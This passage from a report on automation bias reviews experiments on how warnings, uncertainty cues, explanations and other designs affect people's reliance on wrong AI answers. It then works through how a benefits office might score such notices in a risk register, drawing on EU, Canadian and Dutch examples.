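The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues that tested whether experience protects against automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

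*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

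Doctors who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who received the errors had the right first-choice diagnosis in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. These averages understate the effect of each error because they include cases without errors. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those three was about 62%, a fall of nearly 29 points. This happened even though only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

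This trial can't tell us whether training works, because every doctor in it had taken the course. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 points to the same errors, in which case the course halved the damage, or 14, in which case it did nothing. The trial shows only that a large effect remained after 20 hours of training, which is reason enough not to score the risk as solved once staff have taken a course.

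### Stated uncertainty

If answers state how sure the system is, reviewers can concentrate on the doubtful ones. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people and eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were wrong, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for another, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

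Participants answered 63.9% of questions correctly when the AI never expressed doubt and 72.8% when it expressed doubt in the first person. When it expressed doubt impersonally, they answered 67.9% correctly, a gain that could be due to chance. Participants who saw no AI answers did best, at 74.2%, but the AI in the study was wrong half the time, and few organisations would deploy such a system.

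The improvement came from questions the AI got wrong. In the first-person group, participants were right on 43.6% of those when the AI sounded sure and 52.0% when it sounded unsure. The group that never saw any doubt was right on only 33.0%, so seeing doubt on some answers may have made people warier of all of them. But people in the first-person group were also less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25).

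A system can also mark the doubtful part of an answer. Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, gave 120 people an AI search tool and asked which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. On the third pair, the tool's first reply often contained a wrong measurement. When the reply was plain text, 26% of participants chose correctly. The share was 53% when the tool showed in red any measurement to which the model gave a probability of 50% or less, and 58% when it also showed the more probable measurements in green.

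Most people who saw the colours searched again, while most of those who didn't decided after one search. An implausible number alone was evidently not enough of a warning. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, the tool sometimes reported a tiny cargo space for a large car, and no participant who saw the wrong figure searched for it again.

These improvements are large for a simple colour cue, but the conditions were close to ideal. The researchers had chosen a question where the model's wrong figures also had low probabilities, so the red marked real errors. They had also given the tool the correct measurements for every search except the first on the third pair, so a second search was very likely to correct the mistake. A caseworker who doubts the savings limit a chatbot gives may have to read several pages of guidance, and may misread them.

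### Explanations and sources

An explanation should let a reviewer follow the reasoning and notice a gap, and a link to a source should make checking quicker. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two by asking 308 people difficult factual questions and showing them an invented chatbot's answers. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as the chatbot.

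| Chatbot's answer | No explanation or sources | Explanation only | Sources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people follow the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both directions, but adding an explanation cancelled most of their benefit on wrong answers. (People followed wrong answers more than right ones in the first column because the researchers had deliberately picked hard questions, and the wrong answers happened to sound more plausible.)

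Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, the chatbot answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent explanations. Because there were only three contradictory explanations, part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

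Links also help only if people open them. In the same experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't. The people who chose to click may have been more careful anyway. They were still wrong in 63% of these cases, even though the sources were mostly accurate and relevant.

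The form of an explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examines several formats in radiology. According to the news report *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases each, and step-by-step reasoning improved their accuracy the most. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice, possibly because radiologists can check each reasoning step against the scan, while a list mainly makes the answer look thorough. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to check.

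### Descriptions of where a system fails

A description of failure patterns shows reviewers which kinds of cases a system handles poorly. It is more specific than "the AI can make mistakes", but someone must first test the system and sort its errors.

Suppose the benefits office finds that its chatbot is wrong on 32% of questions about couples' savings and 2% of all other questions, and that one question in ten is about couples' savings. The overall error rate is 5%. A caseworker who knew this pattern could carefully check just the answers about couples' savings, which would include 64% of the errors, whereas a random tenth of all answers would include about 10%.

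Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested such descriptions in 2023 with 225 people, who had to detect fake reviews, classify satellite images or identify birds with the help of an AI. The descriptions could make people more accurate by helping them recognise the AI's failures and by encouraging them to rely on it more where it was strong. This greater reliance is useful but carries some risk for the benefits office, because the remaining 36% of errors are in answers that the description implies are safe. The office would also have to repeat the testing after each model update, since the AI's weak spot could change.

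### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers who form their own view first can compare the machine's answer with it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three designs that encourage this, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". One hid the AI's suggestion until the user asked for it, another made users decide first and then let them revise, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers compared these with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

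The analysis included 199 participants, who looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of the pictures. When it did, participants agreed with it 64% of the time under the ordinary designs and 48% under the forcing designs. They picked the right ingredient 8% of the time under the ordinary designs and 27% under the forcing designs, compared with 49% for people who saw the same pictures with no AI. For the complete decision, including the replacement, overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all pictures, the forcing designs made no detectable difference to accuracy.

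Users rated the forcing designs, which required extra thought, as slightly more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also gave them slightly lower ratings for trust and for wanting to use the system, though these differences were not significant. People who trusted or liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so an office that chose between designs by surveying its caseworkers could easily pick the one that let more errors through.

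If caseworkers must work out every answer before they see the chatbot's, the chatbot saves them very little time. The office could reserve this procedure for questions where a wrong answer would cost a claimant thousands of pounds.

### Why specific cues can do better, and when they fail

The next table gives the results on the scale used for the register. Each relative risk compares how often people followed wrong advice, except in the last two rows, where it compares how often they chose the wrong car.

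| Measure | Without it | With it | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction that people must check | 64% | 55% | 0.86 |
| The same instruction, with a lesson on automation bias | 64% | 43% | 0.67 |
| First-person doubt in the answer | 56% | 48% | 0.85 |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 1.06 |
| Links to sources | 78% | 68% | 0.87 |
| Forcing designs | 64% | 48% | 0.75 |
| Doubtful figures in red | 74% | 47% | 0.64 |
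| Doubtful figures in red, others in green | 74% | 42% | 0.57 |

Only coloured figures came close to the 0.54 implied by a one-level drop. Unlike general measures, they directed effort to the answers that needed it. A reviewer who has time to check only one answer in ten carefully will catch most errors if a cue picks the right tenth, but few if told only to be careful.

That advantage disappears if the cue doesn't track real errors. In their 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues assigned expressions of doubt at random. Impersonal doubt raised participants' accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI was wrong (from 32.8% to 48.0%) but lowered it by 11.7 points when the AI was right (from 94.8% to 83.1%). First-person doubt raised accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right.

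These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate a cue must be. Let *w* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong answers with the cue and *f* the share of right answers with it. Let *G* be the gain in accuracy when the cue appears on a wrong answer and *C* the loss when it appears on a right one. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the cue helps when *whG* is greater than (1 − *w*)*fC*, or in other words when:

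*h*/*f* > (1 − *w*)*C* / (*wG*)

If a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time, an impersonal expression of doubt would have to be about 15 times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one to do more good than harm. For first-person doubt, the required ratio is about 7. A cue that appeared at random would have a ratio of 1 and do more harm than good. The invented description of couples' savings has a ratio of about 9, so even a fairly selective cue might fall short if the doubt is impersonal. The required ratios are rough estimates because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions.

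Model probabilities often fail this test, since a language model can give a high probability to a false statement. On the logic questions, for example, the highlighting that Bo and colleagues tested made people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. In the meal experiment, showing the AI's confidence when it was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

One alternative is to have other models judge the answer. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of this approach with 72 doctors. Each doctor assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a rating and a traffic light, both calculated from the ratings of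 three models from different families.

Qazi and colleagues report that doctors with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the participants were professionals who consulted the AI only when they chose to. However, the trial tested the general figure and the traffic light together, so we can't tell how much the case-specific traffic light contributed. The trial doesn't measure the effect of training either, because all the doctors were required to have at least ten hours of training in using language models, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's entry.

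The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more effective than it would be in a clinic. When researchers insert a mistake into one model's answer, other models are unlikely to share it and can often detect it. But real mistakes can be shared by all the models. For example, if a page of benefits guidance is badly worded, four models may misread it in the same way, and the light would be green despite the error.

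### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk AI systems in a way that lets the people overseeing them understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. It also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the output. The EU has postponed these requirements along with the Act's others for high-risk systems.

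In 2024, Kim and colleagues interpreted the draft of Article 14 as requiring "developing and evaluating approaches to prevent overreliance". The adopted wording requires less. It doesn't limit how often overseers may accept wrong output, and a provider could argue that a paragraph in the manual and a training slide make overseers aware of overreliance. Requiring awareness is reasonable, because a regulator can inspect training materials far more easily than judgement, and a reviewer who has never heard of the problem is unlikely to guard against it.

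Awareness of automation bias is not enough to justify credit in a risk register. Attendance lists and quizzes can show that caseworkers took a course and can define automation bias, but not that they approve fewer wrong answers. The students Skitka tested knew that the aid made mistakes, and even overestimated how often, but did not act on that knowledge.

To show that awareness changes decisions, researchers would have to give the same mix of right and wrong outputs to reviewers who had taken the course and to similar reviewers who had not. They would then count the wrong outputs each group approved, the right ones it rejected and the omissions it missed. The 2025 trial in Pakistan would have come close if it had also tested a group of doctors still waiting to take the course. A second test some months later would show whether the effect lasts. Skitka's crew experiment made the necessary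 comparison, though only with students in a single session, and found that awareness reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing what the automation failed to flag). An office that gave its caseworkers the same lesson could therefore claim some credit for reducing approvals of wrong answers, once it had tested them, but none for reducing cases where both the chatbot and the caseworker leave out a benefit.

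## Scoring a mitigation whose effect is unmeasured

The benefits office has to enter a residual score before launch, when nobody has tested its notice on claimants, so it needs a rule for turning limited evidence into a number. The table compares the results of applying five rules to the office's row in the risk register, which starts with a likelihood of 4, an impact of 4 and a score of 16.

| Rule | Treatment of the notice | Residual score |
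|---|---|---|
| Full credit | Assume that it works as the team expects | 8 |
| No credit | Leave the score alone until a test shows an effect | 16 |
| Capped credit | Take off a fixed amount at most, such as 15% | 13.6 at best |
| Graded credit | Let the quality of the evidence decide how much of a measured effect counts | 16 |
| Probability estimate | Estimate the relative risk with a range, then work out the new likelihood | 16, with a likelihood of about 59% |

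### Full credit by assumption

Almost every mitigation is untested when a team enters it in a register, and the people who built the chatbot know it best. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* includes expert judgement among its methods for estimating likelihood. On this view, a team that expects most claimants to heed a clear warning should score the risk accordingly and correct the score later if necessary. Many teams probably do this without deciding to, because they have to enter a second score and would not have listed a measure they thought useless.

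Lowering a score in this way assumes that people will do what the measure requires and that doing it prevents the harm. Davenport (2025), in *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, describes NHS England's arrangements for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. An acceptable use policy requires staff to validate what Copilot produces, and local communications and training should reinforce this. The rule is sensible, but a hospital that lowered a risk score because the rule exists would be assuming that busy staff follow it and that their checks find the errors, and the experiments on automation bias give little reason to assume either.

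Full credit also lets people who usually want to launch choose the residual likelihood. If the limit on the risk score is 10, a team can choose a likelihood of 2 without being dishonest, because nobody has evidence that it should be 3.

Defenders of the rule can answer that the credit should be conditional. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) summarises a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for Dutch schools and universities that rated nine risks as low, but only if the institutions take the recommended measures. One of these is blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, which an administrator can do in minutes and an auditor can confirm. The equivalent condition for the benefits office would be "low if claimants check the answers", but the head of the service can't make claimants check, or confirm from the settings that they do. Conditional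 full credit therefore suits technical controls much better than notices.

### No credit until a test shows an effect

Medicines regulators don't let a company claim that a drug works until trials show that it does, and an organisation could likewise give a notice no credit until tests show that it reduces risk. The 2012 European edition of the medical device standard took this approach to user information, and chemical engineers take it to signs. The main argument for it is that a team with no credit has a reason to run a test, whereas a team that already has credit could only lose it by running one.

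However, giving zero credit is also a guess, because it sets the relative risk at exactly 1 when the best estimate for many notices is probably a little lower. It can also keep useful services from launching. Suppose the office may not launch any service that scores above 12, and the chatbot would help 2,000 people a year claim money they would otherwise miss. With no credit for its mitigation, the chatbot stays offline and those people miss the money, but the row doesn't record their loss. The UK toolkit warns that an inability to identify and assess risks can be a significant barrier to adopting new technology.

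The rule could also lead a busy team to leave out a warning that would take only an afternoon to write, because it would earn no credit in the register. Claimants would then lose whatever small protection the warning would have given them.

A team can avoid both costs by recording a notice without changing the score. The row can list the wording, the owner and the comment "no credit: effect not measured". An auditor can then check that the notice is on the screen, and the team can show that it did the work, without anyone claiming that the notice reduces risk. A notice may be worth having anyway because the law requires it or people have a right to know.

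The chatbot's benefits belong in the launch decision, not in the likelihood score. A director who thinks 2,000 successful claims justify a risk score of 16 can accept the risk in writing. If the team lowers the likelihood score to get the chatbot approved, the director never learns that there was a trade-off.

### Canada's cap on mitigation credit

Canadian federal departments have to complete a risk questionnaire when they automate administrative decisions. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, explains the scoring:

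1. Answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169.
2. Answers to 41 questions about mitigation add up to a mitigation score of at most 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of the maximum, the department takes 15% off the raw score. Otherwise it takes off nothing.
4. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the project in one of four impact levels, each about 25 percentage points wide.

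Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, so a project with 61 mitigation points gets no deduction and one with 62 gets the full deduction. A project with a raw score of 95, which is 56% of the maximum, falls in Level III (high impact). It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but with 62 its score drops to 80.75, or 48%, which is Level II (moderate impact). No project can drop by more than one level, because the deduction never exceeds 15 percentage points.

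The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a system for handling a workload of claims a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. Because 29 is about 38% of the current maximum mitigation score, the mitigations earned no deduction and the final score was also 30.

The same results list notice among the requirements that depend on the impact level, and Level I doesn't require it. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, carrying out the measures required for a level does not change the level. A Canadian department whose project scores above Level I therefore has to post a notice but can't lower the score by doing so.

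The tool's rule for missing information is less cautious. Departments that do not know an answer should choose the option with the lowest score. This is strict for mitigation questions, because an unknown safeguard earns few or no points, but lenient for risk questions, because an unknown danger is scored as a small one.

The 15% deduction is the same whether the mitigations prevent nearly all of the harm or almost none, so it doesn't estimate their effect. A department one point short of the threshold gets no deduction for nearly the same work. But the cap is useful because even a team that answers every mitigation question generously can't lower its project's rating by two levels, as the benefits office did.

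A cap is hard to adapt to the UK scale because, with only five levels, a modest cap on likelihood will often make no difference and a larger one will allow too much credit. Taking 15% off the office's final score gives 13.6, but taking 15% off its likelihood gives 55%, which is still level 4. A cap of one whole level would allow a reduction of about 46%, more than any of the disclaimer experiments found.

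### Grades of evidence and the Dutch review of Copilot

Panels that write clinical guidelines often use a system called GRADE, which rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts as high, and the panel lowers the rating for problems such as small samples or outcomes that are only indirectly relevant. A version for notices might look like this:

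| Evidence for the notice | Credit |
|---|---|
| Randomised comparison on the service itself, counting people who act on wrong answers | The measured reduction, taken from the cautious end of its range |
| Randomised comparison elsewhere, counting the same behaviour | Part of the measured reduction, after a discount |
| Tests of comprehension, trust or intentions | None |
| No test | None |

The benefits office could use the experiment on logic questions as evidence in the second row. A finding that 80% of users understand the notice would belong in the third row.

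A high evidence grade doesn't mean a large effect, though. A large, careful trial might show that a notice does nothing, and a rule that gave two levels of credit for "high-quality evidence" would still give that notice two levels. The grade should only determine what share of a measured effect to count. These shares are somewhat arbitrary, but an organisation can set them in advance and apply them to every team, which is better than letting each team argue its own case.

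The Dutch review of Copilot used a simpler grading system, based on whether Microsoft's measures were sufficient and verifiable. SURF, the IT cooperative for Dutch education and research, commissioned the original assessment from the consultancy Privacy Company, which identified four high data protection risks. VO Council's *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now* (2024) reports the advice that school boards then received.

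Microsoft then took or announced measures against all four risks. In September 2025 the reviewers lowered two of them to low and two to medium. The medium risks were that Copilot would generate inaccurate or incomplete personal data and that Microsoft kept data about people's use of the service for 18 months. Privacy Company explains that a low rating was not justified for these two because Microsoft's measures were not yet enough, or nobody could yet verify them.

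The accuracy risk resembles the benefits office's. PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* describes a test in which Copilot suggested five scientific papers with different titles but the same source reference. Microsoft had promised interface changes to add "friction" and encourage people to verify answers. It kept the details confidential and had not yet released the changes, but the risk rating still fell from high to medium. Microsoft had made other commitments on accuracy, so the promised friction may not explain the lower rating. A strict grader would still give no credit for a feature that users can't yet see.

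SURF planned to review the ratings after six months and warned that the medium risks could return to high. It also asked institutions to pass on complaints about inaccurate personal data. Complaints can reveal which kinds of errors occur, but they are a poor measure of how many errors users catch, because people don't complain about errors they don't notice.

A further assessment in May 2026, seventeen months after the first, left both risks at medium. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026) gives Microsoft's view that the tool complies with data protection law and that users should review its output. An earlier company post, *Microsoft Update* (de Ranitz), called inaccurate output a shared responsibility and made organisations responsible for educating their users. Microsoft's answer to the accuracy risk still depended partly on users checking the output, and the reviewers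 still rated that risk as medium.

*Eerste UT'ers mogen aan de slag met Copilot365-AI* (Kuipers, 2026) reports that the University of Twente planned to start a Copilot pilot with 250 staff in late September 2026, despite the medium rating and although SURF still saw some privacy risks. The university's chief information security officer argued that supporting safe use was better than holding it back. An organisation can therefore withhold credit for a mitigation without blocking a useful system, provided it has a way to proceed while openly leaving the risk at medium.

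### The best published result, with and without a discount

The second row of the grading table requires a discount, and the size of the discount matters a lot. Take the most favourable result for an accuracy disclaimer, in which Bo and colleagues found that the share of people following bad advice fell from 56% to 44%. This is a cut of about a fifth. Applying the same proportion to the benefits office's 65% gives:

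0.65 × (0.44 / 0.56) = 0.51

A likelihood of 51% is still level 4, so the score stays at 16. Subtracting the 12 percentage points directly gives 53%, which is also level 4. But 51% is only just above the boundary, and if the team had started from 60%, it would have reached 47% and could have claimed level 3. Nobody at the office knows whether the starting figure should be 60% or 65%, so a change of level on this evidence would depend mostly on a guess about the inherent risk.

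The 51% is also likely too optimistic. Studies that find an effect are easier to publish, and a team that picks the best of several experiments adds a second round of selection. Some experiments overestimate the true effect by chance, and the one with the most impressive result is especially likely to have done so.

In *RCTs to Scale* (2022), Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos measured how much this matters for nudges, which change how people see a choice without removing any options. They collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial, published or not, that two of the largest American "nudge units" had run. These nudges raised the share of people who did the desired thing by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication,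 which small samples made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

If selective publication accounts for 70% of the 7.3-point gap, correcting for it reduces the original 8.7 points by 5.1 to 3.6, or 41% of the original. Subtracting the whole gap, which gives the nudge units' average, leaves 16%. The next table applies both discounts to the 12-point effect on the logic questions.

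| Discount | Share of the effect kept | Relative risk | Office's likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.79 | 51% |
| Selective publication only | 41% | 0.91 | 59% |
| The whole gap between journals and practice | 16% | 0.97 | 63% |

These discounts are rough. The nudges in the comparison mostly encouraged people to act, for example by signing up for a programme, and did not warn them about wrong answers. Bo and colleagues also preregistered their plan and published their weak results along with the good one, so selective publication may have inflated their figures less than usual. A discount is still needed because the team itself chose the best result.

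Researchers disagree about how severe the publication bias is. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 nudge studies in 2022 and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Later that year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data, adjusting for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04, with an interval reaching down to zero. Other critics pointed out that the effects varied so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular nudge.

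Methods that adjust for missing studies must make assumptions about which ones are missing. DellaVigna and Linos largely avoided this problem because they had the nudge units' unpublished trials, so their comparison is a better basis for a discount. The average effect in practice was much smaller than in the journals but clearly above zero, which supports giving neither full credit nor none.

### A probability estimate with a range

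A team can also combine all its evidence, weak or strong, weighting each piece by its precision. Engineers have used ranges to estimate the frequency of nuclear accidents since the 1970s, and the American road safety regulator sought a similar estimate from Tesla when it asked about the predicted effectiveness of new features.

The estimate starts with a prior, which is the team's view before it has data from its own service. The disclaimer experiments gave relative risks between 0.79 and 1.04, with an average of about 0.9, so 0.9 is a reasonable central value. Relative risks are easier to combine as logarithms, because halving a risk and doubling it are then equally far from no effect. If the team gives its prior a standard deviation of 0.12 on the log scale, it is 95% sure that the true relative risk is between 0.71 and 1.14, which includes the possibility that the notice does harm.

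Now suppose a small pilot finds a relative risk of 0.7, with a standard error of 0.25 on the log scale. Both the prior and the pilot are illustrative. The calculation has four steps:

1. Take logarithms. The prior is ln 0.9 = −0.105, and the pilot is ln 0.7 = −0.357.
2. Weight each by one over its squared uncertainty. The prior gets 1/0.12² = 69.4, and the pilot gets 1/0.25² = 16.
3. Take the weighted average: (69.4 × −0.105 + 16 × −0.357) / 85.4 = −0.152. Its standard deviation is 1/√85.4 = 0.108.
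4. Convert back. The relative risk is e^(−0.152) = 0.86, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.06.

The pilot alone suggests a 30% reduction, but its interval runs from a 57% reduction to a 14% increase. The combined estimate is a 14% reduction, with about a 92% chance that the notice reduces harm at all. Applying this estimate to the office's 65% likelihood gives 56%, with a range from 45% to 69%. The 56% falls in level 4, though there is roughly a 15% chance that the true likelihood is below 50%.

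Anyone who dislikes this result can blame the prior, which has 81% of the weight. A team that wanted a lower score could start with a more hopeful one, and the decimals would make its hope look like a measurement. Trying several priors shows how much this matters:

| Prior | Combined relative risk | 95% interval | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect (1.0, SD 0.12) | 0.94 | 0.76 to 1.16 | 61% |
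| Small effect (0.9, SD 0.12) | 0.86 | 0.69 to 1.06 | 56% |
| Small effect, held loosely (0.9, SD 0.25) | 0.79 | 0.56 to 1.12 | 52% |
| Large effect (0.7, SD 0.12) | 0.70 | 0.57 to 0.87 | 46% |

Only the last prior moves the central estimate to level 3, and the team could not justify it from the published experiments. A colleague can dispute a written prior of 0.7 by pointing to those experiments, but has no stated assumption to dispute if the team only enters a 2 in the likelihood column. The organisation can have teams record the prior before the pilot starts so that they don't adjust it to fit the result.

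### Scoring frequency when a harm is nearly certain

Even a perfect estimate of the notice's effect may not show up in the score, because the likelihood scale works badly for services with many users. Suppose the chatbot gives 10,000 consequential answers a year and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major loss. That would be the case if, for example, 500 of the answers were wrong, claimants acted on 325 of those, and ten of the 325 lost more than £20,000. If the losses are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is:

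1 − (1 − 0.001)^10,000 = 99.995%

Suppose a very good mitigation halves the chance of harm from each answer to 0.05%. The chance of at least one major loss is then 99.3%, which is still in level 5, almost certain. With an impact of 4, the row would still score 20, even though the mitigation would prevent five people a year from losing more than £20,000.

To leave level 5, the office would have to cut the expected number of losses from ten to 1.6, a reduction of 84%. A team that noticed this might conclude that no realistic measure was worth the trouble, or be tempted to exaggerate what its measures do.

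The solution is to score how often the harm happens rather than whether it will happen at all. A fall from ten major losses a year to five is a clear improvement, and a manager can weigh it against the cost of the mitigation. The organisation should record the yearly frequency as well as any band it falls in, because a band covering three to ten losses would hide this improvement.

Frequency also works better when errors are not independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model has misread an important rule, and that if it has, 100 claimants suffer major losses. The expected number is still ten a year, but the chance of at least one is only 10%, which is level 2. The team should record the possibility of a cluster of losses separately, because 100 losses at once may be much harder to put right than ten spread over a year.

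### Several notices on the same claimant

Registers often list more than one notice for a risk. The benefits office might add a consent screen, an AI disclosure and a help page to the line under each answer. If each had a relative risk of 0.8 and they worked independently, the team could multiply them:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.41

Together, the notices would lower the likelihood from 65% to about 27%, which is level 3, although no single notice would move it out of level 4.

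The multiplication is valid only if each notice stops a fifth of the people the others failed to stop. But the notices may all work on the same people. If a fifth of claimants respond to any warning and the rest respond to none, four notices prevent no more harm than one, and the likelihood stays at 52%. In the study that logged people's checking with a browser extension, most participants checked either every answer or none, which suggests that this case is closer to the truth.

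Notices can also weaken each other. A claimant who has clicked past a consent screen and a disclosure may be quicker to ignore the notice under the answer. All the notices also fail if the linked guidance is too hard to understand. Saeri and colleagues did not assess interaction effects in their collection of 831 mitigations, so a team can't look up how two of them combine.

Some mitigations do work better in combination. In the experiment with the misleading economics article, a specific correction removed all detectable influence only when people had also read a longer explanation of how AI systems go wrong. The two texts gave readers different kinds of help, whereas four versions of "please check" all give the same kind.

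A reasonable rule is to count notices that rely on the same person doing the same thing as one mitigation, and to credit the group with the effect of the notice that has the strongest evidence. Another notice would earn credit only if a test showed that adding it to the others reduced risk further.

Measures that work at different points are better candidates for separate credit. If more testing halves the number of wrong answers, and a notice with a relative risk of 0.86 makes fewer people act on those that remain, the combined relative risk is 0.5 × 0.86, or 0.43. This may still slightly overstate the reduction, because testing tends to remove the obvious mistakes first, and the warning that Nahar and colleagues tested on invented answers was less effective for subtle errors than for blatant ones.

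### A model entry for the benefits chatbot

None of the five rules is sufficient alone, but a team can combine them. The entry below gives the notice no credit in the official score until a test on the service justifies it. It also records an estimate with a range, so managers can compare the notice with other measures. The prior comes from published experiments. The row includes the frequency because the score is too coarse to show small changes.

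| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | The language model misreads the guidance, a claimant acts on the wrong answer, and the claimant loses more than £20,000 |
| Inherent likelihood | 4 (assumes that 65% of claimants who get a wrong answer act on it) |
| Inherent impact | 4 |
| Inherent score | 16 |
| Expected frequency | 10 major losses a year from 10,000 consequential answers |
| Mitigation | A notice under each answer: "answers may be wrong, please check" |
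| Intended effect | More claimants check the official page, and fewer act on wrong answers |
| Evidence | Experiments on similar notices gave relative risks of 0.79 to 1.04; no test on this service |
| Estimated relative risk | 0.9 (95% range 0.71 to 1.14) |
| Expected frequency with the notice | 9 a year (7 to 11) |
| Credit in the score | None: effect not measured |
| Residual likelihood | 4 |
| Residual impact | 4 |
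| Residual score | 16 |
| Possible new harm | Claimants reject correct answers and do not claim |
| Condition for a lower score | A test on this service puts the whole range for the relative risk below 0.77 |
| Owner | Head of the benefits service |
| Next review | After the pilot, and after every model update |

The condition comes from the boundary between levels 3 and 4 on the scale, which is 50%, or 65% × 0.77. The range for the expected frequency reflects only uncertainty about the notice's effect, so the true range is wider. The figure of ten losses a year is also an estimate, and the team should revise it as it learns how often the chatbot is wrong.

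After the illustrative pilot, the estimated relative risk would be 0.86 and the expected frequency would be 8.6 a year (range 6.9 to 10.6). The score would stay at 16 because the range for the relative risk would still reach 1.06.

If 16 is above the office's limit, a director has to accept the risk or the team has to change the service. Suppose eight of the ten major losses expected each year come from questions about individual entitlement. Passing those questions to caseworkers who answered them correctly would reduce the expected number to two, whereas the notice would reduce it to about nine. Fewer claimants would get a wrong answer from the chatbot, though those who did would be just as likely to act on it.

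## Measuring a notice's effect in a live deployment

The model entry for the benefits chatbot allows a lower score only if a test on the office's own service puts the whole range for the notice's relative risk below 0.77. A screenshot or display log can prove that the notice is on the screen, but to prove that it works, the office has to compare how people behave with and without it. GOV.UK Chat's research programme, though large, has so far left out that comparison.

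### What the GOV.UK Chat pilots measured

GDS has studied users' awareness of errors since its first live pilot, to which it invited 1,000 people (*The findings of our first generative AI experiment*, 2024). The comprehension figure of just under 80% came later, after GDS redesigned the warnings.

Two more pilots followed, with 10,136 people on the website and 641 in the GOV.UK app. According to GDS's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the accuracy of answers rose from an early 76% to 90%. Users expected accuracy warnings and appreciated the features that made answers easy to check. GDS lists 11 research methods, including 99 timed usability tests, 576 surveys and an analysis of 4,764 user journeys. None is a randomised comparison of people who saw the warning with people who did not, so the pilots can't show whether the warning led anyone to check an answer.

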